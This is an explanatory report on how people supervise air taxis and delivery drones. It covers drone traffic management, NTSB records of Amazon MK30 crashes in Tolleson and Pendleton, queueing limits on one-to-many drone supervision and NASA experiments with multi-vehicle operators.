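# Human Control of Urban Air Taxis and Drone Traffic with AI Assistance

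## What urban air mobility and drone traffic management are, and where people fit in

Urban air mobility (UAM) is the transport of people and goods by small aircraft within and around cities. The best-known UAM vehicle is the air taxi, a passenger aircraft that is usually electric and can take off and land vertically. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Official texts use the term unmanned or uncrewed aircraft system (UAS), which also covers the ground equipment and radio link. Drone traffic management (UTM) is a set of largely automated services that plan drone flights, share those plans and adjust them to keep drones clear of each other and other air traffic, mostly below 400 feet. The European version is called U-space. Much of the research uses the wider term advanced air mobility, which also includes regional flights.

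Drones are further along in commercial use than air taxis. In the United States, companies already deliver parcels beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning that no operator can see the drone directly. They do so under exemptions, since *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the general rule was still under federal review in early December 2026. No air taxi yet has type certification, the design approval that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires before ordinary commercial service, and AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) counted no ticket sales that year. However, Planetizen's *Passengers in New York, California lift off in air taxis* (2026) describes passenger flights under special certificates for market surveys.

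### A parcel flight and a passenger flight

In an example from Wing, the drone delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, a customer orders cold medicine in an app, and a shop worker packs it and requests a drone. Software then makes most of the remaining decisions. Wing says the software plans a route to the shop and on to the customer using weather data, maps of terrain and airspace, and the activity of other drones.

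In the American system, as outlined by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, operators share their planned flights over a data network and adjust them until they no longer conflict. Removing conflicts between planned flights before take-off is called strategic deconfliction. No controller clears these flights by radio. The FAA supplies the current airspace limits and can look into the operators' data when it needs to. Some limits are geofences, digital boundaries that drones must stay inside or outside.

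The drone checks itself before take-off and does not proceed if it detects a fault (Wing, 2021). It rises vertically, flies to the shop, and hovers about 7 metres up while a winch collects the package. It then cruises to the customer, typically at 150 to 375 feet with a load of up to about five pounds, according to the FAA's *Written Re-evaluation of the 2024 Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment* (2025).

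A helicopter crossing a delivery drone's path creates a tactical conflict, a predicted loss of safe distance between aircraft already in flight. Wing once needed human observers for such cases. It now relies on detect-and-avoid technology and ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own positions, according to AVweb's *Drone Delivery Service Wing Gets More Flight Freedom*.

A remote operator on the ground also watches the flights and is responsible for one or more aircraft. At Wing, this person is the pilot in command but has neither a live camera feed nor a joystick, Gizmodo reported. In a joint project of Oregon State University and Wing, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) reproduced the job with Wing's delivery simulator and pilot interface (*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*). One monitor showed the active drones and a weather report, and the other showed nearby crewed aircraft.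 The researchers expected the pilots to notice an approaching aircraft, compare its path with the drones' positions, and act if necessary. When a new weather report showed high winds or low cloud, the pilots were supposed to pause operations. Their decisions concerned the service as a whole and hardly ever the path of one drone.

If something fails on board, the software responds first. Wing says its system checks its own health, flags problems and handles contingencies without needing human interaction on an individual flight. The drone also lands by itself, and more automatic checks then determine whether it is fit for the next order.

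Air taxi flights will at first be much closer to ordinary aviation, because the first services will have a pilot on board. The pilot and the company plan a trip between two vertiports, the landing sites for such aircraft, and battery charge tightly limits their options. The FAA has developed the idea of corridors, reserved routes typically below 4,000 feet, for approval and separation. Inside them, the operators rather than air traffic control would keep aircraft apart (Yamac Sagirli, Zhao and Wang, 2024, *Human-Computer Interaction and Human-AI Collaboration in Advanced Air Mobility*).

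The work of the pilot and the software overlaps most during take-off and landing. The aircraft changes configuration as it moves between vertical and forward flight, often with many rotors running at once. If an engine fails during this phase, the pilot has to assess the failure quickly and may have to override the automation. Even a delayed landing can become an emergency, because hovering drains the battery quickly. *Identifying Human Factors Research for Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Advanced Air Mobility* (Kaliardos, Holbrook and Hobbs, 2024) lists all of these as open problems for the design of controls and displays.

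Several companies want to remove the pilot from the aircraft. Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* lists navigation, detect-and-avoid and emergency management among the aircraft's functions. It puts a fleet manager and a "multi-vehicle supervisor" in a fleet operations centre, where remote hospitality for passengers is a separate function. Tests by two companies in 2026 kept a safety pilot on board. AIN reported that Joby flew an automated Cessna Caravan, a small conventional aeroplane, across the United States while an operator monitored it from the ground. By Joby's account, the safety pilot touched nothing on the eastbound crossing. Reliable Robotics flew another Caravan in Albuquerque with its remote pilot in California.

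### Why controllers cannot direct drones one by one

In conventional aviation, a pilot and a controller make most of these decisions. The pilot flies the aircraft from inside it, and the controller, on the ground, uses voice radio to keep it apart from other traffic. According to Kopardekar's *Enabling Large-scale Beyond Visual Line of Sight Small Drone Operations*, each block of airspace, or sector, has one to three controllers, and only they know where every aircraft in it is, so a pilot must ask them before turning, climbing or slowing down. On long-distance routes, aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically; meeting neither minimum is called a loss of separation.

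All of this takes attention, so the FAA sets a threshold for the number of aircraft in a sector. For a long-distance sector, it is usually 18, give or take three. Supervisors look an hour or more ahead and rearrange traffic or staff if the forecast exceeds the threshold.

The aircraft count is a crude measure of workload, since eighteen aircraft in a line are easier to handle than a few that converge while climbing and descending. In the largest study of this, Kopardekar and others replayed 72 half-hour traffic samples to controllers and supervisors and collected 6,480 data points on workload. In the best case, a model with 52 variables, such as closeness to conflict and number of climbing aircraft, explained 84 per cent of the variation in workload, while the aircraft count alone explained 63 per cent. In the worst case, they explained 32 and 13 per cent. Better measures can help to redraw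 sectors, but they do not remove the limit on what a controller can handle.

Wing's plan for Houston includes up to 75 sites, each making as many as 400 deliveries a day, according to AVweb's *FAA Reviews Wing Drone Delivery Expansion In Houston*. If every site reached its limit, one company would make 30,000 flights a day in one metropolitan area. By comparison, the whole United States had about 45,000 instrument flights a day in 2023.

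Kopardekar, who conceived UTM at NASA in 2013, proposed changing the rule that ties each movement to a human decision. Under "management by exception", the authority tells operators where they may not go and otherwise does not intervene. Private companies, called UAS service suppliers, provide flight planning, coordination and monitoring, and exchange operators' intentions in a standard digital format, while the regulator keeps authority over the airspace.

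Kopardekar is arguing for his own system, and the workload studies behind his argument measured controllers handling conventional traffic, not drones. The inference is still strong, because as long as every change of path needs spoken permission, traffic can grow only as fast as the supply of controllers. But management by exception removes only the routine permissions and leaves the conflicts, which increase faster than traffic does.

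### Who holds the controls

Three forms of control recur in this field. Under direct control, a person steers one aircraft. Under shared control, a person and the automation act on the same aircraft or traffic at the same time, such as when software corrects a pilot's inputs during a landing. Under supervisory control, the automation flies while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes, as Wing's pilots do. "Human-AI teaming" is a looser term for a person and a capable automated system dividing a task and adjusting to each other.

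Sato, Politowicz and colleagues, in *Attentional Considerations in Advanced Air Mobility Operations*, distinguish two degrees of supervision. A manager assigns flight paths but cannot steer, while an assistant only gives the system a goal, such as a batch of twenty deliveries, and steps in when something breaks. They expect one manager to handle perhaps 10 to 15 aircraft, an estimate borrowed from other tasks. In the assistant's case, they assign responsibility for safe flight to the automation. Kaliardos and colleagues hold that humans remain responsible for safety, whether or not they are on board. This disagreement matters for design because an assistant who is responsible for the outcome needs enough information and time to change it, and a system designed on the assumption that the automation is responsible may provide neither.

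The two flights above are demanding for people in three ways. Traffic is too dense for anyone to direct each aircraft by hand. The operator is often not on board and knows the situation only through instruments. Control is divided between the person and the software, so the person has to know at any moment what the software is doing and which decisions it has left to them. Low altitude makes all of this harder because there is less room below the aircraft and less time to react, and buildings create small-scale winds.

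### What is lost on the ground

Without looking at a display, an onboard pilot can hear the engine note change before a failure, feel turbulence or an odd attitude through vibration and acceleration, even in cloud, and smell smoke. A remote operator gets none of this unless a sensor picks it up, a link carries it and a screen shows it. How much that matters is not well known. Kaliardos and colleagues point out that aviation rules require a clear view from the cockpit but have never had to list the other senses, because everyone could assume that pilots had them. As a result, nobody has written a full list of what a remote station would need to replace.

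The radio link is another weakness because it drops out more often than the cables inside an aircraft. Buildings can block the signal, and so can the aircraft's own structure during a turn. Human actions, such as flying out of range or selecting the wrong frequency, are among the most common causes of link problems. The link also adds delay, so a remote pilot often cannot control the bank angle by hand and instead sends commands to an autopilot.

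When the link fails, the drone follows a programmed response, such as flying to a set point or landing. Someone has to decide in advance how long the drone should wait before responding. Reacting to every brief gap disrupts nearby traffic and teaches operators to ignore the alarm, but waiting too long uses up the time in which someone could have helped. Controllers also need to know beforehand what the drone will do so they can clear the space.

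Delay also affects voice communication. FAA policy calls for an average one-way delay of less than 250 milliseconds between pilot and controller. Over a satellite link, the delay can be long enough that a remote pilot hears a gap in the conversation, presses the transmit button and talks over someone else.

An onboard pilot crashes with the passengers, which Joslin, in *Remote control*, calls "shared fate." He believes that the absence of shared fate for remote pilots encourages risk-taking, and he quotes crews from American military drone accidents, one of whom said, "I think it just fell out of the sky." He also cites experiments in which remote pilots manoeuvred less aggressively when their station moved with the aircraft.

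The evidence for this idea is limited. A few transcripts chosen for their tone cannot show that distance caused the attitude, let alone the crash. The motion experiments changed what pilots felt without putting them in danger, so the pilots may have flown more gently simply because they had better information about the aircraft. If so, that is good news for designers, who can add vibration or engine sound to a ground station but cannot make the pilot share the aircraft's danger. The question matters for an air taxi carrying passengers with no pilot on board, but it hardly arises for parcel drones.

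### What "AI" covers here

Sato and colleagues use "automation" to mean technology that takes over, to some degree, a function that a person used to perform. The technology doesn't have to involve machine learning. Much of the automation that researchers have studied in air taxis and drone traffic follows fixed rules or searches for a path, and only part of it is machine learning.

A rule links a condition to an action, such as keeping the aircraft on the ground if a pre-flight check finds a fault. A path planner compares possible routes. One common method, A* search, divides the airspace into cells and repeatedly extends the route with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. As long as the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* finds the lowest-cost route on the program's map. Machine learning instead derives behaviour from data or practice. In deep reinforcement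 learning, for example, a neural network selects actions in simulation, and training adjusts the network to increase the numerical reward it receives for good outcomes.

The literature does not always distinguish AI from conventional algorithms. Yamac Sagirli and colleagues credit "AI" with optimising flight paths, managing traffic and analysing data in real time, though a conventional algorithm could readily do some of those jobs. They mention deep reinforcement learning as one approach to resolving conflicts.

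Readers of the experiments need to know whether the system used fixed rules or a trained network. A planner with fixed rules gives the same answer to the same inputs, so operators can learn its habits and engineers can sometimes prove what it will do. It typically fails by calculating correctly from wrong information, such as a map with a missing obstacle. A trained network can respond differently to two situations that look alike to the operator, and engineers have to test it by sampling its behaviour. Good results with a rule-based planner are therefore weak evidence that people will work well with a learned one, or that the same tests would be enough. Findings about human attention carry over more easily, because boredom depends on how rarely the system needs help, however it was built.

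### An old warning about watching machines

*Ironies of Automation*, published by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983, is the classic statement of that problem, written with process plants and flight decks in mind. She argued that designers automate a task because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining job is to watch and to take over when the machine fails. But skills fade without practice, and someone who has only been watching has a poor sense of the system's current state. Takeovers also tend to come at difficult moments, since the machine has just failed to cope. Better automation makes this worse because operators get fewer chances to practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

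Laboratory work supports much of this. Sato and colleagues review experiments going back to 1948 in which people's ability to spot a rare signal declined within half an hour. In a simple flight simulation from 1993, consistently reliable automation made its users complacent. In a 1999 experiment, workload fell as automation took over more of the task, but people were slower to recover when it failed. Sato and colleagues also cite evidence that handing tasks back and forth between person and machine can help. The tasks in these experiments were mostly simplified, and the reviewers call for experiments in realistic settings.

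Kaliardos and colleagues cite a finding that airline pilots step in to manage an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights. Most of those malfunctions would not have ended in an accident, so the figure does not measure lives saved. It does show how often crews handle routine problems that don't appear in accident statistics. When there is no crew on board, other people or automation must handle them.

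Delivery drones may be a partial exception to Bainbridge's rule. Adams and colleagues found that Wing's pilots stayed engaged throughout hour-long simulated sessions, understood the situation well, and had a workload mostly in the normal range. However, Wing was a partner in the study, and only six pilots took part in the busiest condition. Every second ten-minute block contained an event that needed attention, and the pilots knew roughly when the new weather report would arrive. The study therefore doesn't show how well they would notice a stray helicopter near the end of a long, uneventful shift.

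## Two delivery drones hit the same crane in Arizona, 2025

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones flew into the same construction crane in Tolleson, a city west of Phoenix, about nine minutes apart. The second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first crashed. In the simulations with Wing's pilots, every event that needed a decision appeared on one of their two monitors, but the published accident record contains no sign that the crane appeared on any screen at Amazon, before or after the first collision.

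The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American aviation accidents, opened a case for each drone. NTSB Reports, an independent search site, reproduces both case narratives, which are more reliable on timing than the early press accounts. Police said the two drones were flying "back to back", according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025). Gizmodo reported that they were returning to the warehouse, but according to the flight data, both were on the way out, less than two minutes after departure.

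### Minute by minute

The drones were MK30s, the main model of Amazon's delivery service, Prime Air. An MK30 takes off vertically on six propellers and then flies on its wings at up to 73 mph, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Each drone flew north and then turned east, on a route planned at about 200 feet above the ground. The crane stood about 1.25 miles north-east of the departure point.

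| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at the building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:40:10 | The second drone, still at the delivery centre, powers up |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49:03 | The first drone's data end at about 200 feet, some 150 feet west of the crane |
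| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58:04 | The second drone begins to descend from about 200 feet |
| 09:58:08 | Contact with the second drone ends at about 60 feet, some 160 feet east of the crane |

The crane operator felt the first impact, stopped work and was still investigating when the second drone hit the stationary boom. A battery fire broke out on the ground. The NTSB recorded no injuries, although Gizmodo reported that one person needed to be checked for smoke inhalation. The sky was clear, the wind calm and visibility 10 miles, so weather does not explain either collision.

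The heights are less certain than the times. The crane operator estimated that the boom reached about 197 feet and that both drones struck it between 150 and 165 feet up. But the first drone's last recorded altitude was about 200 feet. Its times and distance imply an average speed of roughly 60 mph, so it was then less than two seconds from the crane. It could have lost 35 feet or more in that time only by dropping almost in free fall, so the operator may have guessed low, or the recorded altitude may have been too high. Either way, a route at 200 feet gave no useful clearance over a 197-foot boom, and this crane can reach about 300 feet.

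### A scan that came half an hour too early

Amazon told the NTSB that its ground crews normally scan the surroundings from a rooftop in the morning and again around midday. On 1 October the crane was already at the building site when the morning crew looked, but nobody raised its boom for at least another half hour. The NTSB does not say how well the crew could see the site, or whether their instructions covered a crane parked with its boom down.

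Under this schedule, a crane that goes up just after the morning scan can stay unnoticed for about five hours, and one that goes up in the early afternoon, until the next day. Hourly scans would have given the crew a chance to spot this one by about 09:00, well before the first strike. From 1.25 miles away, a 197-foot boom looks more than three times as tall as the full moon is wide, though a lattice boom is thin, which makes it harder to see.

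The gap between scans matters more as traffic grows. In a draft assessment for six planned sites in Florida, the FAA cited Amazon's projection of up to 1,000 MK30 flights a day from each site. At that rate, hundreds of flights could leave a site between a morning scan and a midday one.

### What the onboard sensors may have detected

Besides rooftop scans, Amazon relied on an onboard detect-and-avoid system. When the company won FAA approval in 2024 to fly without human observers along the route, it said this system let drones dodge planes, helicopters, balloons and other obstacles, according to FLYING's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval*. The system did not keep either drone clear of the crane.

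The NTSB narratives contain no sensor data, so several explanations remain possible. The sensors may have missed the crane's open latticework or detected it too late. The software may also have prioritized avoiding other aircraft during cruise and checked for fixed objects mostly near the ground.

The second drone lost about 145 feet in its last four seconds, which could help show whether it detected the crane. The simplest explanation is that it hit the boom and fell, but FLYING pointed out that it may have started descending before the impact. In a February 2025 test, another MK30 had descended after detecting a drone overhead. If the Tolleson drone also started descending before it hit, its sensors may have detected the crane a second or two too late. Engineers would then need to extend the warning distance, but if the drone never detected the crane, it would need different sensors or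 software.

### What the remote crew could have known

The narratives do not mention the remote operators. In NTSB Reports, the data fields for the second drone list two uninjured people without identifying them, and those for the first drone list nobody. The two people could be Amazon staff or workers at the site.

In comments on an FAA draft assessment, the California Attorney General (2026) described drone delivery as generally relying on supervisory control of several flights at a time, with manual control as a fallback. It is not known how many flights the Tolleson crew was watching, or whether one person was responsible for both drones. High workload is one possible factor, and NASA has studied it in experiments with one operator supervising many aircraft. The record also omits what the displays showed, what alarms sounded and which commands the crew could send.

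Until 09:49, an operator with no view of the crane would have had no reason to intervene. After that, people at the building site knew that a drone had hit the boom and that the crane was still standing. Amazon's staff could have grounded other drones, but the NTSB describes no call or message between the two groups before the second strike. Even a skilled and attentive remote crew could therefore have failed to prevent that strike because nobody had told them about the crane.

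### Lost contact as a reason to stop flights

Amazon may have had a warning from the drone itself. A wrecked drone would probably have gone silent or reported a fault soon after the crash, and it would not have continued along its route. Investigators downloaded the flight data after recovering the wreck, so the end of the data does not necessarily mark when the control room lost contact.

A drone can lose contact for reasons ranging from a building blocking the signal to a crash. The AAIB (2026), the British air accident investigator, recorded a case in which a 4 kg model aircraft lost its radio link, stopped responding and flew away, and nobody has found it. An operator looking at a frozen symbol on a map cannot tell whether a drone has briefly lost its signal, flown away or collided with something.

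Even so, an ambiguous signal can justify a pause. Suppose, using invented figures, that contact drops harmlessly on one flight in 1,000 and that a drone hits a new obstacle on one flight in 100,000. Then only about one lost contact in 101 means a collision. But if the obstacle stays in place, the next drone on the same route after a lost contact faces a risk of about one in 100, up from one in 100,000. At 1,000 flights a day, a rule to hold departures on that route after every lost contact would apply about once a day, almost always unnecessarily. Those holds may still be justified to avoid a second crash.

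But with a hundred false alarms for every real one, staff may stop checking. A better rule could be to wait a minute or two for the link to return, check whether the drone had reached its programmed fallback point, and hold only flights due to pass its last known position.

In Tolleson, 7 minutes and 22 seconds passed between the end of the first drone's data and the second drone's departure. Staff could have waited two minutes for contact to return and still had five minutes to cancel the second flight. Once the second drone was in the air, they had 1 minute and 43 seconds before they lost contact with it. The NTSB does not mention whether Amazon had a rule for holding departures after losing contact with a drone.

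### Amazon's response and the missing probable cause

Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries on Thursday, the day after the crashes, and said they would resume on Friday, according to *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025). By then it had finished an internal review. The company was confident that neither the drones nor their supporting technology had been the problem, according to AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*, and it planned to change its procedures to account for a skyline that can change during the day.

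Amazon may have meant only that no component broke. If it meant that the whole system worked as intended, then the system could not be trusted to keep a cruising MK30 clear of a new crane, and the rooftop scan was the main protection. That would be hard to reconcile with the company's 2024 description of its detect-and-avoid system. Checking for cranes more often would make a first collision less likely, but preventing a second one also requires a person or software to stop flights when a drone goes missing.

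The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, an American group for private pilots, argued in its response to the FAA's proposed drone rule that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem, FLYING reported. The two impacts alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because one unnoticed crane explains both. Better evidence is that Amazon launched another drone along the same route more than seven minutes after the first crash. The NTSB may still settle some of this, but NTSB Reports lists both cases as "factual report", with no probable cause.

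### Identical drones can fail in the same way

Two MK30s had already crashed at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December 2024. One cut power to its propellers at 217 feet while preparing to land, and the other did the same at 183 feet four minutes later, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025).

The NTSB's probable cause for one of the crashes, quoted in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, was an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", followed by a loss of power. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* summarised a fuller account by Bloomberg. The drones measured their height with lidar, which times the reflections of laser light. A software change had made the sensors more sensitive, and faulty readings caused the software to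 register a landing and shut off the propellers. Earlier Amazon drones had "squat switches", metal prongs that detected contact with the ground, but the company removed them from the MK30.

Bloomberg also reported that light rain had made the readings worse, but FLYING reported that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The NTSB may have relied on a weather station that missed a light shower. The disagreement matters because Amazon could avoid the fault by grounding its drones in wet weather, but only if the fault never appears in dry air.

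The crashes in Pendleton and Tolleson had quite different causes, but in both places the second drone faced the same danger as the first. Drones with the same software, sensors and maps do not fail independently, so squaring the small crash probability of one flight will badly understate the chance of two crashes in a row. News of the first crash is also more useful to a fleet operator than to the pilot of a single aircraft, if it arrives before the next drone meets the same hazard.

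### How the NTSB coded an automated flight

Accident records should help regulators learn what people and the automation each did wrong. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on another MK30 crash, in Pendleton on 21 February 2025, shows how hard that can be. Amazon was testing the drone's "safe contingent land" function, an automatic landing in response to a hazard. Staff placed a cart in the delivery area, and an employee deliberately flew another drone above the MK30 as it hovered there.

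The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, but it struck the cart on the way down. After coming to rest, it made an unplanned vertical climb, began to oscillate and crashed. Amazon reported no mechanical failure or malfunction before the accident.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the unmanned aircraft system's "failure to maintain clearance from an obstacle", which led to a loss of control. Yet its coded findings, the standard labels attached to each case, include "Personnel issues" and "Aircraft control - Pilot". The report describes no commands from the pilot during the descent, the landing or the second climb. Anyone searching the findings would count this accident as pilot error and could miss it when looking for faulty automation.

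The label may reflect the pilot's formal responsibility for the flight, or facts the NTSB left out of its short report. The agency also stresses that it does not assign blame. But researchers use accident databases to compare human and automated performance, and labels like this one can make automation look safer than it is.

Other investigations have produced more specific findings. The NTSB concluded that preventable errors before and during a 2024 drone show in Orlando led to a drone striking a seven-year-old boy, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). The AAIB went further in a brief note on a British accident, stating that the remote pilot had relied on an obstacle-avoidance system that was not designed to detect power lines, and that the pilot's video view did not provide enough information to keep clear. The much longer Tolleson narratives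 cover neither the limits of the automation nor what a pilot could see.

### Wires leave only seconds

On 20 November 2026, an MK30 delivered shampoo to a back garden in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, and hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away. It lost a propeller, struck a neighbour's garage and became tangled in power lines, according to Gil (2026), in *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation*. Nobody was hurt. "All of a sudden I realized it's under a wire," said the customer, Jim Brennan, quoted by Kimmins (2026) in *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*.

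Brennan had only moments and no evident way to stop the drone. Even if he had been on the phone to Amazon's control room, an operator would hardly have had time to understand him and send a command. Protection against wires therefore has to come from the drone's sensors or from decisions people make before the flight, such as which gardens are suitable. Amazon has since put Brennan's home on a no-drone list.

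The company had encountered this hazard before. In November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, also while climbing after a delivery. That drone made a contingent landing, and the NTSB decided not to investigate. The Michigan crash has drawn more attention, and both the FAA and the NTSB are investigating it, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026).

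Amazon told Gil that such incidents are extremely rare and that its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day. At that volume, crashes can be rare per flight and still happen regularly. One crash in every 100,000 flights would mean one about every 17 days.

### Testing whether the warning arrives in time

An operator can intervene only if information reaches the control room in time. A test that begins with a clear alarm on the operator's screen measures the operator's response but not whether the information arrives, which may have been what failed in Tolleson. A fuller exercise would add an obstacle to a simulated route after the morning scan, without telling the crew, and have one drone stop transmitting there. A tester playing the crane operator would try to report the strike using only public contact details. The researchers would time how long it took someone to hold the next departure.

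The time allowed for stopping the next flight should depend on the traffic. More than seven minutes were available at Tolleson, but if a site spread 1,000 flights evenly over a twelve-hour day, a drone would leave every 43 seconds. Not all would take the same route, but on a busy route a person would have little time to notice a missing drone, rule out a radio fault and stop the next flight. The software would have to hold departures on that route by itself, and people would then find out what had happened and decide when flights could resume.

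## NASA's experiments with one operator supervising many aircraft

The person who has to notice a missing drone and stop the next flight may be watching dozens of others. In an m:N operation, a crew of m people supervises N aircraft, with N larger than m, so one pilot with 20 drones is a 1:20 operation. In slides from about 2020, NASA listed 1:4 as the initial goal for small drone delivery and 4:400 as the long-term goal. The FAA has since allowed one pilot to fly 100 drones. Experiments suggest that watching 76 drones is about as easy as watching 30 when all are working normally, but researchers have hardly tested what happens when several need help at once.

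### Permission for 100 drones

Under Part 107, the FAA's rule for small drones, a person may operate only one drone at a time unless the agency grants a waiver. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing allows up to 100 drones per remote pilot from September 2025 to September 2029. It requires observers to watch the airspace for at least two miles around each drone, and each drone must have an independent system that can end its flight safely. An earlier *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing, valid from May to August 2025, allowed 50 drones, only at sites closed to everyone outside the operation.

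The current waiver does not cover Wing's paid deliveries beyond visual line of sight, which still rely on exemptions. Zipline, another drone delivery company, may have a similar ratio for paid flights. In slides that ICAO published, Zipline lists a ratio of 1:100 among its "key enabling approvals", next to its commercial launches in Arkansas and Texas, but does not name the regulator that approved it.

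Other waivers are much stricter. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Zipline allows ten drones per pilot, at sites with restricted access. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for Manna, a third delivery company, also allows ten, flying no higher than 210 feet. Pilots at both companies must be inside the area of operation, while Wing's can be anywhere in the continental United States. Neither company may use its waiver for paid carriage. The FAA decides each application separately, so the figures of ten and 100, which are not measured human limits, probably reflect what each company requested and documented.

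### How long a drone waits for help

An operator's workload depends on how often the drones need a person and how long each problem takes, as well as on how many drones there are. The fraction of an hour that the operator spends intervening is called the utilisation:

utilisation = N × interventions per aircraft-hour × minutes per intervention ÷ 60

If each drone needs one 90-second intervention per flight hour, twenty drones would create 30 minutes of work an hour, a utilisation of 0.5. Forty drones would fill the whole hour, and with more than forty, work would arrive faster than the operator could finish it.

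The practical limit is lower because requests do not arrive at even intervals. Two drones may need help in the same minute, and one of them has to wait. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait before the operator starts on a problem is:

average wait = minutes per intervention × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

The average wait is 1.5 minutes with 20 drones. With 36 drones, utilisation is 0.9 and the average wait is 13.5 minutes, so an 80 per cent increase in fleet size makes the wait nine times as long.

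In the model, requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and the length of an intervention varies widely around 90 seconds. The operator handles problems in order, one at a time, loses no time switching between them and has no other work. The queue is also "open": new requests keep coming at the same rate however many drones are already waiting. In a real fleet, a drone waiting for help does not usually send another request. Correcting for this cuts the average wait to about 1.2 minutes for 20 drones and 4.5 minutes for 36. Real operators also have to watch the rest of the fleet and work out what has gone wrong, which lengthens the wait again.

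Good estimates need operational data, so in the same slides NASA proposed working with Loon, Alphabet's balloon company, to measure "service time", the time an operator spends on an aircraft, and "neglect time", the time the aircraft can go without attention.

One intervention per flight hour may be far too high an estimate for a delivery drone. For *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), ASSURE, a university research alliance funded by the FAA, consulted industry experts. They expected a drone to have an unexpected event about once a week, and usually to deal with it by itself. If each drone flew 40 hours a week, 100 drones would have a total of 2.5 events an hour. At 90 seconds per event, these would take less than four minutes of the operator's time each hour. A ratio of 1:100 therefore looks comfortable if problems come one at a time.

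### When every drone needs help at once

Now suppose a storm reaches all 20 drones at once and each needs a separate 90-second intervention. The last drone has to wait 28.5 minutes while the operator handles the other 19. ASSURE assumed that a delivery flight lasts at most 20 minutes, so the last drone might run out of battery before the operator gets to it. With 100 drones, the last would wait almost two and a half hours.

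Like storms, a network failure or a faulty software update can require interventions across a whole fleet at once. At Tolleson, both drones encountered the same crane. A low average rate of problems per drone does not rule this out, because the average is the same whether the problems are spread over a month or occur in the same minute.

The drones can avoid the queue by landing or flying home without waiting for a person, or the operator can give one command to all of them. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, describes an experiment that included such group commands. It was a human-in-the-loop simulation, meaning that real people operated simulated aircraft. Ten licensed drone pilots each supervised four drones that mapped a wildfire and the progress of bulldozers clearing lines around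 it.

Each pilot flew four trials of about 15 minutes. In two, one drone's battery drained abnormally fast. In the other two, a weather inversion reduced visibility for all four drones. The pilots chose from a library of "plays", or preset actions: return to base, land immediately, or add one drone's remaining route to another's. They could apply a play to one, several or all of the drones.

An automated assistant was available in half of the trials. It displayed a mission risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a chat message when the score changed. At a score of 50, it recommended a play and preselected it for the affected drones. The pilot could type "why" to see the reasons and could choose a different play. The researchers had scripted the changes in risk, so the trials tested a way of presenting advice, not a system's ability to assess risk.

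The assistant made no significant difference to the pilots' performance, workload, trust or situation awareness (their understanding of what was happening). The average workload rating was low both with the assistant (20.9) and without it (22.4). The pilots still seemed to prefer having it.

The scenarios may have left the assistant little to improve. The researchers classed the weather problem as "high complexity", but it called for only one recommended play, while the battery fault called for two. The pilots rated the two problems as almost equally demanding. This is encouraging for the storm calculation, because the weather problem affected four drones but pilots did not have to handle it as four separate tasks.

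But a group command works only when the same action suits every drone. If some have too little battery to return, or their landing site is occupied, the operator has to handle those drones individually again. Dulchinos and colleagues plan to develop the assistant for such mixed cases, including poor visibility combined with unexpected battery drain.

### From one drone to twelve at Langley

NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia built its own ground control software to study how people supervise several aircraft. Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues reported two early usability studies in *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*. Six operators each completed 17 simulated flights, and seven operators flew real drones while observers in the field kept the drones in sight. The operators loaded flight plans, launched the drones and watched them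 reroute around traffic or closed areas. In some scenarios, they ordered an automatic emergency landing.

Operators in these two studies controlled one drone at a time, so the results concern the quality of the display, not how many drones a person can handle. On an 18-item questionnaire, they rated usability and the interface highly and the quality of information slightly lower. MPATH can show which directions are safe to fly and which three emergency landing sites are best, but the drones in these tests could not send the data needed for most of this. The missing data would matter more with 20 drones, because the operator would have less time to work out what each one was doing. Politowicz and colleagues also carried out a multi-vehicle assessment and used the ratings and comments from all this work to recommend changes to the display.

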